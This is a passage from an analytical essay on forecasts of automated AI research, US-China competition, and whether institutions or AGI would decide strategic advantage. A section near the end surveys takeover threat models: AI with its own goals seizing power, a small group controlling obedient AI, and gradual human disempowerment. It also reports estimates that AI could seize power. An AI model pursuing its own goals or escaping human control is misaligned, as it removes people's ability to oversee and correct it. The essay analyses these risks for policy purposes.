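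Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access. Its figures come from benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

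These are reasons to doubt the exact figure more than the direction. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

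The acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue the rate of progress had hardly changed. Comparisons of public American and Chinese models may therefore understate the American lead, unless Chinese laboratories are also holding back equally strong models.

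### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published much shorter forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. By this they mean that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

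They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
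| Extend the productivity gains that laboratory staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to software research from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model in which better software alone keeps accelerating progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

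These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several of them use Anthropic's data, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these dates would move later. But three of the methods ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates could be too late.

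The project's earlier forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the next few years in which AI automates research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows the same reversal in the team's forecasts for AI that beats top experts. Their dates moved later during 2025, then earlier, to between September 2027 and September 2028.

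Fast AI progress would not necessarily lead to American domination. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft could cut a lead of many months to a few weeks. China would still need enough chips to run the stolen system at scale, so its chip shortage could matter even more after a theft.

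### Why AI might still spread slowly

The best-known opposing view comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" in contrast to superintelligence, and apply it to electricity and the internet too. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. In a later talk, Narayanan gave an example from programming, in which the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters.

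Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do, because of regulation and the time organisations need to change. This is close to Ding's theory of diffusion. Their forecast is based on institutions and doesn't require AI progress to be slow. For example, a hospital might take years to approve a diagnostic system even if laboratories released a much better one every month.

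Narayanan updated the argument after Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 showing how many of its research tasks AI had automated. He wrote that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects the same in research. Even once AI can do every task that somebody can specify, he expects the pace to be limited by the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which people will still do. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas. He discounted the current limits on AI's creativity because developers might overcome them soon, so his case doesn't rest on AGI being far away.

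METR's findings count against the part of this forecast about research. Progress on Anthropic's benchmarks did accelerate, even though people still did the work between tasks. AI research may be the field where institutions slow adoption least. A laboratory that builds an AI tool can use each new version in its own work the same day, without waiting for a customer or, usually, a regulator. Recursive self-improvement needs rapid adoption only in AI research, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts wouldn't prevent it.

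Adoption elsewhere still fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since most working-age people worldwide didn't use generative AI in early 2026. Even the critical essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

Narayanan also accepts that closed-loop self-improvement, with no people in the process, could end the balance that keeps humans in control. He thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. He and Lifland and colleagues therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. They differ mostly on whether people will remain a bottleneck in AI research, which METR can continue to measure.

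### An uneven balance between two powers

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl predicted an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep their lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl had told the Carnegie Endowment that China was best placed to turn "bits into atoms".

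By late 2026 much of this had come true. The best Chinese models were still some months behind, developers abroad used them heavily, and China led by a wide margin in humanoid robots. Part of Kahl's reasoning was that allowing H200 sales would make a divided outcome more likely by giving China good enough chips, but few of the chips reached Chinese companies.

Kahl argued that a country leading in one of these fields wouldn't necessarily gain ground in the others. Recursive self-improvement is the main possible exception, because an edge in AI research could also help with robots, weapons and factory design. If METR's speed-up stays confined to AI laboratories, Kahl's two-power balance could last for many years. If AI systems that do research become equally good at engineering, American companies could use them to close the gap in robotics, although the companies would still have to build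 the factories.

Automated research would also make chips more valuable. Kahl puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and China's at around 10%. If, for simplicity, both countries devote the same fraction of their chips to AI research, the United States has seven times as many for that purpose. In Cotra's model, with equally capable human researchers, this would give it about 2.6 times as much research effort (the square root of seven). If AI did the research, the chips would supply the labour as well as run the experiments, and the American advantage would rise to seven times. The constraint explanation would then become stronger as AGI approached. Institutions would still be part of the explanation, since American capital markets helped pay for the chips.

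The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, warns that unless the United States builds more generating capacity and revives its manufacturing, China might do better once computing power stops being the main bottleneck. That could happen if factories and electricity became scarcer than AI, but automating research alone would make it less likely.

### A toy example: a lead against wider use

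Forecasts of rapid progress and forecasts of slow diffusion differ partly over arithmetic. In an invented example with two countries, AI capability doubles every three months in both. A country's useful output from AI is its capability multiplied by the share of its economy that uses AI. That share is 20% in the leading country and 60% in the other.

The other country uses AI three times as widely, so the leader's AI has to be more than three times as capable for the leader to produce more with it. If capability doubles every three months, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable, and the leader produces 2 × 20 = 40 units of output while its rival produces 1 × 60 = 60. With a six-month lead, the leader produces 4 × 20 = 80 units and is ahead. The two countries produce the same amount when the lead equals the time capability takes to triple, which is 3 × log₂3, or about 4.75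 months.

| Capability doubles every | Lead needed to overcome wider use |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 4.75 months |
| 1.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months |

A seven-month lead is therefore too short if capability doubles every six months, but more than enough if it doubles every three months. Faster progress helps the leader even if its lead stays the same length.

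It also reduces what a country gains by spreading AI more widely. Doubling the share of the economy that uses AI always has the same effect as doubling capability. If the leader raised its share from 20% to 40%, the lead it needs would shrink by three months if capability doubles every three months, but by only one month if capability doubles every month. Adoption also can't exceed 100% of the economy, while capability in this example can grow without limit.

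The effect is stronger if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its doubling time falls to 1.5 months, while its rival's stays at three months. The leader then overtakes its rival in total output in less than two months.

Real economies are more complicated than this. A model twice as capable may not be twice as useful to a dentist, and firms often need time to adapt to each new system. If companies used year-old models, a lead of a few months in the laboratory would add little to output at first. The 20% and 60% are also not estimates for the United States and China, since Americans probably use AI more than Chinese people do.

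The slow diffusion of AI through the economy is a good argument against sudden economic domination, but a weaker one against sudden military domination. A government that wanted to disable its rival's weapons would need its best AI in only a few agencies, and the share of shops and factories using AI would hardly matter. Total output is therefore the wrong measure for a decisive strategic advantage.

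### Who would control a decisive system?

Supporters of the institutional explanation can reply that a company operating under particular laws, rather than "the United States", would build a decisive system. Institutions would determine whether the company's founders, its board, the president or Congress controlled the system, and whether they used it to cure diseases, make money or subdue a rival. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* describes frontier laboratories as indispensable partners for governments and "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". An American laboratory could have the strongest AI in the world for months before the US government understood what the laboratory had. In China, the Communist Party would probably take control sooner, because it already has more ways to intervene in companies.

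Institutions also affect whether anyone reaches that point. Lifland and colleagues' forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. Whether the pause and agreement they want will happen depends on company charters, regulators and treaties.

The counter-reply is that a decisive system might destroy the institutions that were supposed to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways this could happen:

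- AI with goals of its own could take power from everyone, including its developers.
- A small group could keep control of obedient AI and use it to dominate everybody else.
- Competition could push companies and governments to hand over one decision after another, until people no longer had any real influence over them.

The possibility that a small group could control AGI is the most direct challenge to the institutional explanation. Presidents and party leaders now depend on millions of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, some of whom can refuse to cooperate. Courts and elections get much of their force from this dependence. A leader whose AI could do those people's work would need their cooperation far less, and even a centuries-old constitution might not restrain that leader.

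Way Into AI reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, thinks the chance of AI seizing power in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably do what they intend.

The two arguments apply to different times. Institutions could have the most influence just before AGI, when people still have to decide whether to train the system, who may use it and what safeguards it needs. They could then lose most of that influence once AGI exists. A law that required outside approval before a laboratory fully automated its AI research might matter more than any industrial policy of the previous 20 years, even if it later became unenforceable. How much influence institutions kept after AGI would depend on whether the system obeyed anyone and how many people controlled it.

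### What forecasts and scenarios can show

Forecasters can check whether their assumptions are consistent and see which ones matter most. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, can change the acceleration they assume and see how far their dates move. Their methods are little help in predicting what governments will do. A forecast that AI will replace researchers in 2027 covers the pace of progress at the frontier, but not how widely people will use that AI or who will control it.

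Scenarios such as *AI 2027* add those details, but each detail makes the whole story less likely. If the argument for a decisive advantage needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, but it illustrates how someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. A government might reasonably prepare for a 33% chance of domination, so the scenario could cause a race even if it is probably wrong.

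In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman identify three open questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or progress unevenly, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on diffusion. They recommend testing a policy against several combinations of answers instead of relying on one. Tight security at laboratories does well in this test because it helps whether breakthroughs are the key to dominance or just valuable trade secrets.

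Several things that observers can measure in the next few years would help to settle the dispute.

| What to watch | Would suggest AGI overrides institutions | Would suggest institutions still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | The speed-up passes three times and keeps rising without faster growth in compute | It levels off because people or experiments become bottlenecks |
| Gap between the leading countries | It widens quickly once one laboratory automates its research | Copying and theft keep it to a few months |
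| Use outside laboratories | AI redesigns factories and weapons within months | Approval, training and construction still take years |
| Control of laboratories | Their leaders ignore boards, courts or governments and nobody can stop them | Boards, courts or governments delay or stop major training runs |

A widening gap would support the argument from self-improvement only if China had enough chips, since a shortage could produce the same gap. Public models would also be a poor guide if laboratories kept their strongest ones for internal use, so outside groups such as METR would need access to laboratories in both countries. They have had some access in the United States, but no comparable study of a Chinese laboratory exists.

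The forecasts for 2027 will be among the first to face a clear test. The latest date in the table of methods is mid-2028. If laboratories train at full speed until the end of 2028 and still need their human researchers, Lifland and colleagues will have overestimated the pace. If governments or companies halt training before then, the forecast will remain untested, and the halt will be evidence that institutions could change the course of AI at a critical point.
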